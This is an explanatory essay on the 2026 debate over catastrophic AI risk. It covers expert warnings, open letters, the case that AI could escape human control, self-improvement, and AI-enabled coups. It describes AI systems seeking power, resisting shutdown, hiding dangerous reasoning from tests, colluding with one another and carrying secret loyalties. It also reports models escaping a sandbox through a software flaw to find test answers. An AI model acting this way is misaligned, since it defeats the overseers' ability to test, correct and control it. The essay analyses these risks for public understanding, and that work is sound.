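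Some of Hinton's alarm comes from Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who helped invent training on people's ratings and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Christiano told the Toronto audience that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Hinton called this forecast terrifying and planned to repeat it to a group of government leaders, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026). The two men's warnings are therefore not independent evidence. Christiano put the odds of a takeover at roughly even if AI companies build as fast as they can and nobody intervenes, though he thought the risk would remain exceptionally high even with realistic policies.

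Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal who chairs the International AI Safety Report, worries especially about AI agents that act on goals of their own. He wants scientists to work out how to design AI that is "fundamentally incapable of harming people", whether through misalignment or misuse (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). In 2025 he founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop his "Scientist AI", which would explain the world and estimate how likely a statement is to be true, but would have no goals and take no actions. The plan's weakness is that a user could ask such a system which action would best achieve a goal, then have other software carry it out. Companies also have a commercial reason to prefer agents because, as Hassabis observed in Delhi, independence makes AI more useful.

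Bengio emphasizes who makes decisions about AI more than the company heads do. In July 2026, he called for "collective, democratic choices" about AI's effect on the economy and warned that market forces could leave most citizens behind, according to the Associated Press' *Hundreds of economists say ‘we must act now’ on AI’s economic impact* (2026).

Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), he traces the danger to giving machines fixed objectives. If an objective leaves out something people value, a capable machine may sacrifice it, and may resist being switched off because it cannot achieve the objective once it is off. Russell proposes instead building machines that are uncertain about what people want and so have a reason to ask and to accept correction.

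In October 2025, Russell argued that developers should have to take "adequate safety measures" because they themselves say their technology has a significant chance of causing human extinction. People who doubt the forecasts can still accept this argument, since a company that announces such a risk is in a poor position to object to being asked for proof of safety. Altman moved towards Russell's view in November 2026, when he proposed requiring proof of adequate safeguards.

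### Staff who warn about their own companies

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first main stage of building a language model. In posts quoted by TheWrap (2026), he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake. He wrote that people at Anthropic had, but felt they must reach superintelligence first because nobody else would act responsibly.

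Two researchers still at Anthropic publicly backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He said the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Samuel Marks, who leads work on scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise AI that is more capable than they are), wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could come within a few years, and that more senior staff were generally more concerned. He said developers carry on because of commercial incentives and a belief that they are racing against less responsible rivals.

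These statements are about future systems. Hubinger rated the risk from present models as low and said he feared superintelligence produced by recursive self-improvement. Coxon told CNN that the worst current models could do was hack into something and perhaps damage infrastructure, according to International Business Times' *(VIDEO) Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill*. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up* reports that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he predicted that it would have to cut corners as the pressure grew. He suggested a temporary ban on improving models' abilities.

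Anthropic declined to comment. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, suspected that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing" as Anthropic and OpenAI prepared to list their shares, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds AI*. That explains Coxon's behaviour poorly, because he left Anthropic after only four months, before he became entitled to any shares. Hubinger and Marks kept their jobs, so a financial motive is harder to rule out for them, though few companies would choose to tell the public that they have no plan for their most important safety problem.

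Coxon, Hubinger and Marks are well placed to know what their colleagues say in private, but they cannot speak for everyone. Hubinger and Marks work on safety, a field that tends to attract people worried about AI, and Marks gave no figures to support his claim about senior staff.

### What the joint letters ask for

People who sign joint letters often agree on less than the headlines suggest. In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed it, and so did Altman, Hassabis and Amodei. No leaders from Meta had signed when the center issued its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The statement includes no probability, no account of how extinction might happen and no policy. Someone who thinks the chance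 of extinction is one in a thousand could therefore sign it, and Amodei could sign it and still write in 2026 that theory alone cannot show such an outcome to be probable.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, launched a more demanding statement in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only when there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and control it, and strong public support for doing so. Signatories include Hinton, Bengio and Russell, as well as Steve Bannon, Susan Rice and Prince Harry. The institute's published list of prominent signatories included none of the three company heads. thezvi writes in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the statement's introduction mentions dangers ranging from economic obsolescence to extinction, so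 people can sign for very different reasons.

The signatories did not specify who would enforce the prohibition, how much agreement counts as consensus or how regulators would recognise a superintelligence before it was finished. They also interpret the demand differently. Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a request for safety measures. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, who also signed, called superintelligence "completely unnecessary".

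Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced a letter about jobs that Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford University and three colleagues organised in July 2026. Its signatories think AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster, bringing large job losses as well as higher living standards. They ask economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study these effects and build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" so that AI complements people. The first 200 or so signatories included 16 Nobel laureates, and nearly 2,000 people had signed within days. Hassabis did not sign, although The Decoder wrote that his own argument sounded similar.

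Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) attributed this breadth of support to wording that was "tight and vague". The letter recommends no particular policy. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, signed because he wants to redirect AI away from AGI, which he considers an agenda for displacing people from meaningful work. Jack Clark also signed, although he co-founded Anthropic, which is trying to build AGI. Both men want to steer AI, but may disagree about the direction. John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution objected that policymakers would be acting before they had any idea what they were doing, and was glad that nobody had steered the steam engine. His objection is stronger against the signatories' call for new institutions than against their call for more research.

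A month earlier, The Wall Street Journal had surveyed 16 leading economists about AI's effect on jobs. Eight expected no net change, five expected losses and three expected growth, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026). An economist in any of these groups could have signed the letter, because it describes only what AI "could" do.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) appeared on July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. A few days later, 1,324 employees of leading AI companies had signed it, including Amodei, OpenAI's Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao (Willison, 2026). They wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI's abilities could then grow faster than people could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately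 pacing automated AI development.

The employees asked for tools to slow AI development but did not ask anyone to use them yet. They did not describe the tools, say when to use them or mention extinction. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, praised this restraint because it allowed people to sign without endorsing a particular view of the risks. In comments on the letter's website, signatories expressed widely differing views. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because a plan is better than a panicked response to a crisis, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

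In OpenAI's August 2026 letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, the company joined Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other organisations in warning that AI-enabled cyberattacks would become far more widespread within months. They asked every organisation to fix its most dangerous security weaknesses, governments to help pay for the defence of essential services, and AI companies to provide models, funding and training. Hürriyet Daily News' *Top tech companies urge global response against AI cyber threats* (2026) noted that they gave no funding figures. They did not offer to slow the development of the models that make attacks easier, and several sell the kinds of defensive tools they recommend.

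News reports can make a letter sound stronger than it is. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, wrote that staff had urged the government to slow AI development, but they had asked only for the means to slow it. TheWrap described the August letter as preparation for an age of superintelligence, but the word "superintelligence" does not appear in the letter.

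A signature shows that a person was willing to endorse a letter's wording, but not which reasons persuaded them or whether they would accept a stronger version. The number of signatures is also hard to interpret without knowing how many people saw the letter and declined. Not signing does not necessarily mean that a person disagrees. Altman did not sign the staff letter, but in an interview published the same day he said the industry might have to pace AI development, according to The Standard's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn*. He worried that coordination could look like collusion between companies or an attempt to capture their regulators.

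### AI as a normal technology

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect superintelligence built with today's methods to kill everyone, while LeCun thinks language models will never lead to general intelligence. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree with such warnings for a different reason. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform society, but over decades and under human control.

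They argue that a new ability has to pass through several slow stages before it changes the world. Developers must turn it into a useful product, people must learn to use the product, and organisations must rearrange their work around it. Factories, for example, gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned buildings and production lines, which took about 40 years. Hospitals and other places where mistakes are dangerous have even more reason to move slowly.

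Narayanan and Kapoor also think the main defences against misuse belong outside the model. A model asked for a persuasive email has no information on whether the user is a marketer or a fraudster, but an email provider can detect that the same message went to thousands of strangers with a suspicious link, and block it. They therefore prefer to strengthen society's defences rather than restrict who can build AI, since they think restrictions would concentrate power and create single points of failure. They regard catastrophic misalignment as speculative, partly because they expect that a system would have to perform reliably on minor tasks before people trusted it with important ones.

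The events of 2026 support some of these claims and weaken others. The essay's argument is about how quickly abilities spread through society, so AI's mathematical discoveries do not refute it. A more serious challenge is how quickly Anthropic handed most of its programming to Claude. But AI is unusually easy to adopt at Anthropic, because its staff build the tool themselves and programmers can often test code within minutes. The economist Brynjolfsson sees "a notable change in the profession" towards taking rapid disruption seriously, as Shivam reported in *Economists, tech leaders urge governments to prepare for AI job disruption*, though a change in expectations is weaker evidence than a change in the economy.

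The advice about defence is still sound, and the companies behind the August letter recommend much the same approach, including fixing old software, limiting what each user or program can do and adding several layers of protection. But slow adoption is a problem for this strategy, because a hospital that takes years to adopt AI may take just as long to repair its computer systems, while a criminal can use a new model the day it comes out. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that this is a reason to spend money on defences now.

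The Hugging Face break-in is harder to fit into their account, because nobody decided to trust OpenAI's models with access to another company's computers. According to OpenAI, the models found an unknown flaw in the software around their test environment, reached the internet and searched for the answers to their test. So an AI system may gain access without earning people's trust. But the models escaped through a familiar kind of security flaw, which engineers can repair, so the incident does not show that ordinary security methods will fail against every future system.

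### The dispute over present harms

Some researchers object to the attention that extinction receives. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Margaret Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major, who had warned of the dangers of large language models in 2021, criticised the letter Musk signed in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause. They argued that its focus on imagined future systems distracted from what companies were already doing: exploiting workers, taking people's data, flooding the world with synthetic media and concentrating power. They also thought that talk of powerful digital minds hid the responsibility of the people who build and sell AI.

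Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, replied to this kind of concern when he released the extinction statement that May. He said that governments and companies had to address immediate risks such as misinformation as well as the possibility that future AI could threaten human existence. Some later campaigns have addressed both kinds of risk. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) opposes systems that improve themselves without human direction or resist shutdown, and also calls for companies to be honest about what their products can do. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees addressed a current use of AI earlier in 2026, when they signed a letter seeking limits on military AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*.

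Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested whether warnings about existential risk distract people from AI's immediate harms in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, some participants read headlines about AI causing a catastrophe. The headlines made them more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which concerned participants more. This is good evidence that readers can hold both worries at once. It is weaker evidence about politicians and charities, who have limited time and money and must sometimes choose which harms to address. An outside audit of an AI company could look for both kinds of harm, but some measures address only one. For example, a filter that blocks instructions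 for biological weapons does not help an underpaid worker who labels the training data.

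## The argument that people could lose control of AGI

People who fear losing control of AI are usually thinking of systems more capable than today's. Nobody can experiment on a machine that doesn't exist yet, so their case rests largely on an argument about how it would behave. Amodei, who accepts only part of the argument, says that the usual version goes back at least 20 years. It has four steps:

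1. An AI system can achieve almost any goal more easily if it has more resources and stays in operation.
2. Training on many different tasks may teach a system to seek resources and avoid shutdown.
3. A capable enough system that did this could overcome human opposition.
4. If AI systems design their own successors, people may have too little time to notice the danger and correct it.

### How the steps work

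Philosophers call the claim about useful means "instrumental convergence" because very different goals lead to the same intermediate ones. Suppose a company tells an AI system to develop a cancer drug. Money, computing power and access to laboratories would all help. So would preventing anyone from switching it off, as Russell warned, or retraining it for other work. The system would not need to fear death to do any of this. *The Problem*, a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares such a system to the chess program Stockfish, which has no feelings but skilfully changes its plans whenever its opponent gets in the way. In Hindustan Times' *A ‘Godfather of AI’ Remains Concerned as Ever About Human Extinction*, Bengio says that people choose the goal they give an AI system but do not check the sub-goals it adopts along the way.

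This is the safest step in the argument because it concerns only which methods would help a system achieve its goals, and leaves open whether a real system would use them. People, for example, rarely rob banks, even though the money would help with most of their goals.

The argument therefore depends heavily on training. Developers reward a system for completing tasks such as writing an app or proving a theorem. If gaining more control over its surroundings helps with many of these tasks, the system may learn to seek control whatever the task. Amodei suggests that the system might acquire a general tendency to seek power, or it might reason about each new task and repeatedly conclude that power would help. MIRI adds that customers want AI that finishes long projects despite setbacks, and that the same persistence would make a system hard to stop.

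But developers can also penalise a system during training whenever it exceeds its permissions. The system may then learn to respect them, or to exceed them only when nobody is looking. The argument cannot show which will happen.

Amodei thinks his "country of geniuses" would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to. It could act in the physical world by seizing control of robots and self-driving cars, or through people, who already do a great deal of work for others they have never met. Bengio expects that such a system could get people to act for it by persuading them, threatening them and manipulating public opinion. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* sets aside the question of motive and argues that AI systems with only roughly human skill at research and planning could be numerous enough to defeat humanity if they worked together against it.

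AI systems would depend on people to run power stations and repair data centres, at least at first. A system that planned well would have reason to behave itself until robots could do that work. This would give people more time, but it would also mean that years of good behaviour were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed.

### The strong version: Yudkowsky and Soares

In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI president Nate Soares argue that people who build superhuman AI will lose control of it by default, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025).

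They think developers have no reliable way to choose a system's goals. Engineers write the training program, but training produces the network, and nobody can inspect the network to determine its goals. MIRI describes AI as something people grow rather than design, and its main analogy is evolution. Natural selection favoured humans who passed on more of their genes, but humans did not come to care about that above all else. They came to like sugar and fat, which were once good signs of nourishing food but now lead them to junk food. A superintelligence might likewise pursue something that matched its developers' wishes during training but not afterwards.

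MIRI also expects AI to pass the human level quickly. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero began with no knowledge of the board game Go and surpassed every human player in three days. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. Developers can also give an AI system more hardware, while the width of the birth canal limits the size of a human brain. Engineers normally learn from failure, but if a superintelligence failed badly enough, nobody would survive to learn from it. MIRI therefore thinks developers must solve many of the problems on their first critical try.

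Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that very smart systems would rearrange the world for their own "weird purposes" and that people would die as a side effect. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligence would not keep people as workers, because they would only slow it down when it built a power plant or designed an experiment. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

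The weakest step in the argument is from "developers will not get the goals exactly right" to "the result will be a catastrophe". Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has since joined Anthropic, addresses this step in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* He grants that the worry about alien motives has force. But he argues that developers could aim for a system that follows instructions safely, without needing its long-term aims to stay safe if it pursued them to the extreme. Its odd motives would matter only if they led to disaster in situations it actually encountered. Similarly, an image-recognition program that mistakes a doctored picture of a gorilla for a school bus may still sort holiday photographs well.

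Carlsmith finds this most reassuring for systems of intermediate ability, which could then help people make later ones safe. Yudkowsky and Soares are less hopeful about getting such help, largely because they expect the intermediate stage to be short.

### Amodei's moderate version

Amodei accepts that training can go badly wrong, but he has a different view of what it produces. He thinks a language model picks up many humanlike motives and characters, which he calls personas, from the human writing it is trained on. Later training mostly selects among these personas and adjusts them. It can also teach a model how to do its work, so the model need not derive its methods from its goals alone.

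Amodei argues that AI systems develop many strange behaviours, that some of these will be coherent and persistent, and that some of those will be destructive. In a very capable system, one destructive behaviour could be enough to cause disaster. Models are trained on many stories in which AI rebels, for example, and might come to expect the same of themselves. A model might take a moral idea to an extreme and decide that humanity deserves to die for the way it treats animals. It might conclude that it is playing a video game whose aim is to eliminate the other players, or it might have a power-hungry personality, as some people do. Amodei compares this to bringing up children, most of whom learn not to harm others, though a few go on to do terrible harm.

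| Premise | Yudkowsky and Soares | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Where a system's aims come from | By-products of training, probably alien to people | Largely humanlike personas learned from text |
| How it pursues them | More relentlessly as it gets better at long tasks | Partly through learned habits and rules, so it need not seek power |
| Whether training leads to disaster | Yes, by default | Possibly, but neither inevitably nor even probably on theory alone |
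| Whether developers can correct their mistakes | Not once a system is superintelligent | Often, though they may find some too late |
| Whether a hostile system could win | Yes | It would have a fairly good chance |

Amodei's version is harder to refute because it does not depend on AI going wrong in one particular way. It is also less informative, because "some fraction" could mean one system in ten or one in a billion, and he gives no way to work out which.

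### Whether Amodei understates the danger

Critics who are more worried than Amodei think he misrepresents them. He says pessimists assume that an AI system would fixate on a single narrow goal. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, calls this a straw man and quotes Yudkowsky's reply. Yudkowsky says he often described a superintelligence that wanted only paperclips because one goal is easier to explain than a hundred. He says a system that wanted paperclips, staples and giant mechanical clocks would produce the same result.

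Yudkowsky is right that adding goals does not make a system safe, but Amodei's objection was also about how a system pursues its goals. A programming agent might understand that seizing a data centre would help it finish its work and still only write the code, because training had given it the habits of a programmer rather than a determination to finish by any means.

Mowshowitz expects those habits to matter less as AI improves. He thinks a sufficiently advanced system would overcome its psychological quirks and act almost optimally, much as people do when they master a field. The analogy is weak because a chess grandmaster plays better moves than a beginner but is not necessarily more ruthless away from the board. Amodei's evidence is also limited, because it comes from models far less capable than the ones his critics fear.

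Their best criticism, which Mowshowitz and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt both make, is that the essay treats the country of geniuses almost as the point where AI stops improving. Fifty million geniuses would soon start building better AI, and any safety method would then have to work on systems far more capable than they are. Amodei supports this criticism himself when he writes in the same essay that AI might be only one or two years from building its next generation alone.

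He has since moved towards his critics. In September he made AI self-improvement his first concern and called on AI companies to slow down, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development*. He still has not adopted Yudkowsky and Soares's view that disaster is the default outcome.

### LeCun's objection: where would the drive come from?

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, Bengio, thinks the argument confuses intelligence with a desire to dominate others. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, LeCun (2019) argues that this desire comes from a survival instinct, which animals evolved and AI lacks because it did not need to evolve. The fact that many very intelligent people work contentedly for less intelligent bosses offers some support for his view.

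LeCun is right that intelligence alone does not make anything want power, but instrumental convergence does not require an instinct for power. MIRI argues that shutdown is an obstacle for any capable system directed at a goal. Bengio suggests that AI systems may also pick up some evolved human behaviours, such as lying and self-protection, because they learn largely by imitating people. Amodei's fear that an AI could develop a power-hungry persona rests on much the same idea.

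LeCun's other reason for calm is that he does not consider today's language models intelligent and so does not see them as dangerous, as he told Handelsblatt in *The entire industry is digging the same trench*. This reason does not apply to the AI that comes after them, and in LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, he says he has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in every domain.

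According to El Destape's *Está delirando*, in October 2026 he blamed the Hugging Face break-in on poor isolation and said that the agents had done what their designers built them to do. Yudkowsky and Soares could agree with much of that. A system that does the job it was built for, but by means nobody chose, is very close to what they fear. Better isolation is a sensible remedy as long as AI systems are too weak to break out of it.

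### Could AI systems keep one another in check?

No single person can easily take over the world, partly because other people would resist. Amodei doubts that many AI systems could restrain one another in the same way, because they are much more alike than people are. Companies train them by similar methods and may derive most of them from a few base models, so a flaw in one could appear in many at once. A small number of hostile systems might also use weapons that are easier to attack with than to defend against. Mowshowitz adds that a person can be in only one place at a time and eventually dies, whereas an AI system can run as many copies as its hardware allows.

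Yudkowsky and Soares worry that AI systems would cooperate with one another. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they suggest that the systems might inspect each other's minds to check that a promise is sincere, or build a new system together that they could all trust. People could not take part in such deals as equals. The AI systems might respect one another's property and still take ours, just as a farmer who takes a hen's eggs does not expect his neighbours to call him a thief. Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and the power to make all the big decisions. They can't say when or how the humans there would take charge, but are confident they would.

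The example of the mice is meant to show that a legal right means little without the power to enforce it. It is less clear whether AI systems could make secret agreements. Rival companies have good reason to hide from each other how their systems work, and any tool that let one AI system inspect another's internal workings might also let people inspect both. A balance of power could therefore help if the systems really differed and at least some of them reliably reported the others, but it would help much less if they were all copies of one model.

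### Would tests catch the problem before release?

The tests that companies run on models before release might not reveal dangerous aims. Amodei considers it unsafe to rely on them, because Anthropic has already found a model that could sometimes tell it was being tested. A model with harmful aims might behave well until it was released. MIRI compares such tests to judging whether somebody would abuse great power by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching. It also warns that if developers reject models whose reasoning looks dangerous, they may end up with models that hide that reasoning.

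One answer is to examine a model's internal workings as well as its behaviour. Amodei compares this to opening a watch that still keeps good time and finding a part that is about to fail. By January 2026, Anthropic's researchers could identify tens of millions of patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas people understand, and had begun using these methods to look for deception in new models. MIRI quotes specialists in the field who said in 2024 that they still did not understand how the networks function. The two claims are compatible because a researcher may recognise millions of patterns without knowing how they combine to produce a plan.

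Another answer is to evaluate models earlier. The Tribune's *Must slow the pace down* (2026) quotes Amodei's promise in September to give outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic's systems, equal to an employee's, so that they could assess models during training. Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026). This access would help evaluators catch problems that appear inside a company before release and make it harder for the company to hide them, but it would not help much with a model that could deceive its own developers.

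Tests are still worth running, especially on systems that are not yet good at concealment. But a clean result provides less reassurance as models become more capable, which is when people need it most.

### How self-improvement could shorten the time to react

The mathematician I. J. Good called runaway self-improvement an "intelligence explosion". Suppose a company needs 12 months to replace its first model with a second, and each new model halves the time it takes to build the next. The third model arrives six months after the second, the fourth three months later, the fifth six weeks after that, and the sixth about three weeks later. That makes five new models in just over 23 months. If the halving continues, every later model will arrive before 24 months have passed.

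Now suppose a thorough safety check takes two months. Testers finish checking the third model a month before the fourth replaces it, but they are still checking the fourth when the fifth arrives. Soon they are several models behind, although they work as fast as they did at the start.

The result depends heavily on the assumed speed-up. If each interval is a fixed fraction *r* of the one before, an endless series of models takes 12 ÷ (1 − *r*) months in total, which is two years if *r* is 0.5 and ten years if *r* is 0.9. If *r* is 1 or more, because each model is at least as hard to improve on as the last, progress does not accelerate.

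Some of the work may also be hard to automate. Suppose six of the original 12 months go on experiments and training runs that cannot be shortened, and each new model halves the time needed for the rest. The intervals between models are then 12, 9, 7.5 and 6.75 months, and never fall below six. The company ends up working almost twice as fast, but there is no explosion and the testers can keep up.

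The evidence from 2026 does not give a value for *r*. AI now writes most of Anthropic's new code and helps OpenAI's researchers run more experiments. Amodei believes this use of AI has contributed to the recent acceleration, but outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the acceleration comes from it and how much from spending on larger computers.

Choosing what to investigate seems to be harder to automate. *Five Hours To Decide Everything*, a 2026 newsletter article, describes a test in which Princeton researchers gave an AI system the central questions of unpublished research projects and asked the original scientists to grade its papers. Over six days the system reviewed the literature, dealt with broken equipment and ran hundreds of experiments, and people had to intervene only three times. But although it had 42 hours for exploration, it settled on a direction after five and never reconsidered.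 The scientists rejected both papers, giving them scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The test suggests that the need for people's judgement is one of the things still slowing recursive self-improvement. But the newsletter's conclusion that such self-improvement cannot start until AI has better judgement is too strong. Two papers are a small sample, and research can still speed up a great deal if people choose the direction and AI does nearly everything else, as in the example where half the work resists automation.

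For people to lose control of an AI system, it would also have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, getting access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*. Axios reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged current systems incapable of causing a loss of control. If self-improvement is slow, people will have time to watch these abilities develop, which could make a takeover much less likely. Going by intuition, one commenter on the LessWrong version of *The Problem* guessed that three years of working with near-human AI would make a takeover about a third as likely.

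### What argument alone cannot settle

A review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, names three questions the book leaves open: how hard it is to align AI with human aims, whether a misaligned system would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. Researchers can investigate the first by studying how training shapes behaviour in existing models, and the third by measuring how quickly AI research is speeding up. They cannot safely stage a real contest between humanity and a superintelligence, so the second may remain a matter of judgement.

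People also disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. Harlan Stewart of MIRI, whom Mowshowitz quotes, complains that AI companies demand definitive proof that their work will destroy the world before they will change course, when they should have to show that it won't. Amodei replies in his essay that strict rules burden people who doubt the danger and may turn out to be right. Hinton's proposed regulator would put the burden of proof on companies, as Stewart wants and as governments already do when they license bridges. But engineers can calculate the load on a bridge, and nobody yet knows how to do anything similar for a superintelligence, so requiring proof of safety would for now amount to a ban. MIRI would welcome a ban, while Amodei wants companies to keep building, but more slowly.

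## The arguments about concentrated power and competition

An AI system that did exactly what its owners wanted could still leave almost everybody else powerless. A small group could use it to seize control of a country. Even without a coup, people could gradually lose their influence if employers and governments stopped needing them. Companies or states that fear one another may also take risks with AI that all of them would rather avoid. The case for these dangers rests mostly on historical comparisons, economic reasoning and mathematical models with assumed numbers. No known coup has depended on AI, and researchers have hardly begun to measure how much influence people are losing to it.

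### Seizing power without followers

Rulers need soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and any of them can refuse. In August 1991, the hardliners who tried to take over the Soviet Union failed partly because special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building. Amodei argues that AI could remove this check, because machines could do what people would find too cruel.

He names four means. The first is fully autonomous weapons. Powerful AI could direct millions or billions of armed drones, which could defeat any army and follow every citizen around. The second is surveillance. If AI could break into any computer and make sense of the messages it found, it could list everyone who disagreed with the government, including people who had never openly said so. The third is propaganda. A personal AI agent might get to know someone over years and use that knowledge to shape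 all their opinions. The fourth is strategic advice. A "virtual Bismarck" could plan a ruler's diplomacy and wars and work out how best to use the other three means.

Some of these dangers are closer to reality than others. Armies already fight with drones in Ukraine, though not yet with fully autonomous ones, and China already uses AI to watch its citizens. The evidence that a government could use AI propaganda to brainwash most of a population is much weaker. Amodei points to users who fall in love with chatbots or develop delusions while using them, but these cases show only that AI can strongly influence some people.

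Amodei ranks the possible culprits, from the Chinese Communist Party down to AI companies, by their access to AI, their political power and their record of repression. The Party scores highly on all three. Democracies have laws that normally stop them from turning the army and intelligence services on their own citizens, but AI tools need so few operators that a government could get around those safeguards. Undemocratic countries that host large data centres could seize them, although running a frontier model would not enable them to build a better one. AI companies have the models, the expertise and, in some cases, daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of users, but they come last because they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure. He suggests that they publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware or let one person use huge amounts of computing power without being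 accountable for it.

Researchers at the organisation Forethought worry more about individuals than about countries. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three routes to power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him. The head of an AI company could build a secret loyalty into military robots, which would pass the army's security tests and obey him later. Or a few insiders could keep the best AI for themselves and use its skill at planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design to gain influence until a coup became possible. According to the paper, the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects, and even established democracies are at risk.

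This puts the heads of AI companies alongside presidents and generals, whereas Amodei puts the companies at the bottom of his list. Secret loyalties are a good reason to rank them higher, because a company that could hide one in its AI systems would not need its own army. Davidson and colleagues want outsiders to check AI systems for such loyalties, companies to share their best models with several groups, and governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. However, each additional group with access to a model could misuse it or let someone steal it.

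One commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that a plotter would also have to trust AI systems to seize power for him and could not easily use people to supervise them. If the systems were misaligned, they could keep the power for themselves.

The case is weakest on timing. An army would have to hand much of its force to AI before a leader could do without soldiers, and armies may adopt AI as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals to. A plot that relied on hacking and persuasion could happen sooner, but it would still have to overcome soldiers who could refuse orders.

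### Nuclear weapons and other defences

A country that feared conquest by drones could threaten to answer with nuclear weapons. Amodei doubts that this would always deter an attacker, because powerful AI might find a way to locate and destroy nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. He admits that all of this may be impossible. He also argues that a state might take over a country with surveillance and propaganda alone, so gradually that there was never a clear moment to retaliate.

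Countries might also defend themselves with their own drones and better cybersecurity. Amodei thinks they could do so only if their AI was comparable to the attacker's, and he fears that the leader in AI could use each generation to build the next and pull further ahead. His argument depends on runaway self-improvement, and whether that will happen is still an open question. He adds that even a balance of power between states would not protect their citizens, because rival powers could hold each other off while each repressed its own people, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

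Amodei argues that the United States and its democratic allies should lead in AI and contain the autocracies. Because this would itself concentrate power in a few governments, he also wants strict limits on what they may do with AI at home, perhaps including a constitutional amendment.

### Wealth as political power

Someone with enough money might achieve some of this without force. John D. Rockefeller's fortune once equalled about 2% of the American economy. Amodei puts the same share today at about $600 billion, and Elon Musk's fortune in January 2026 at roughly $700 billion. Amodei can imagine AI and chip companies valued at about $30 trillion and personal fortunes well into the trillions.

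Amodei worries most about ordinary people losing their bargaining power. A government has to listen to its citizens partly because the economy cannot run without them. If AI did nearly all the work, people could still vote, but they could no longer put pressure on the government by striking. Amodei thinks the process may already have begun. Data centres account for a substantial part of American economic growth, which gives the government a reason to protect AI companies, and he complains that technology companies have become reluctant to criticise the government.

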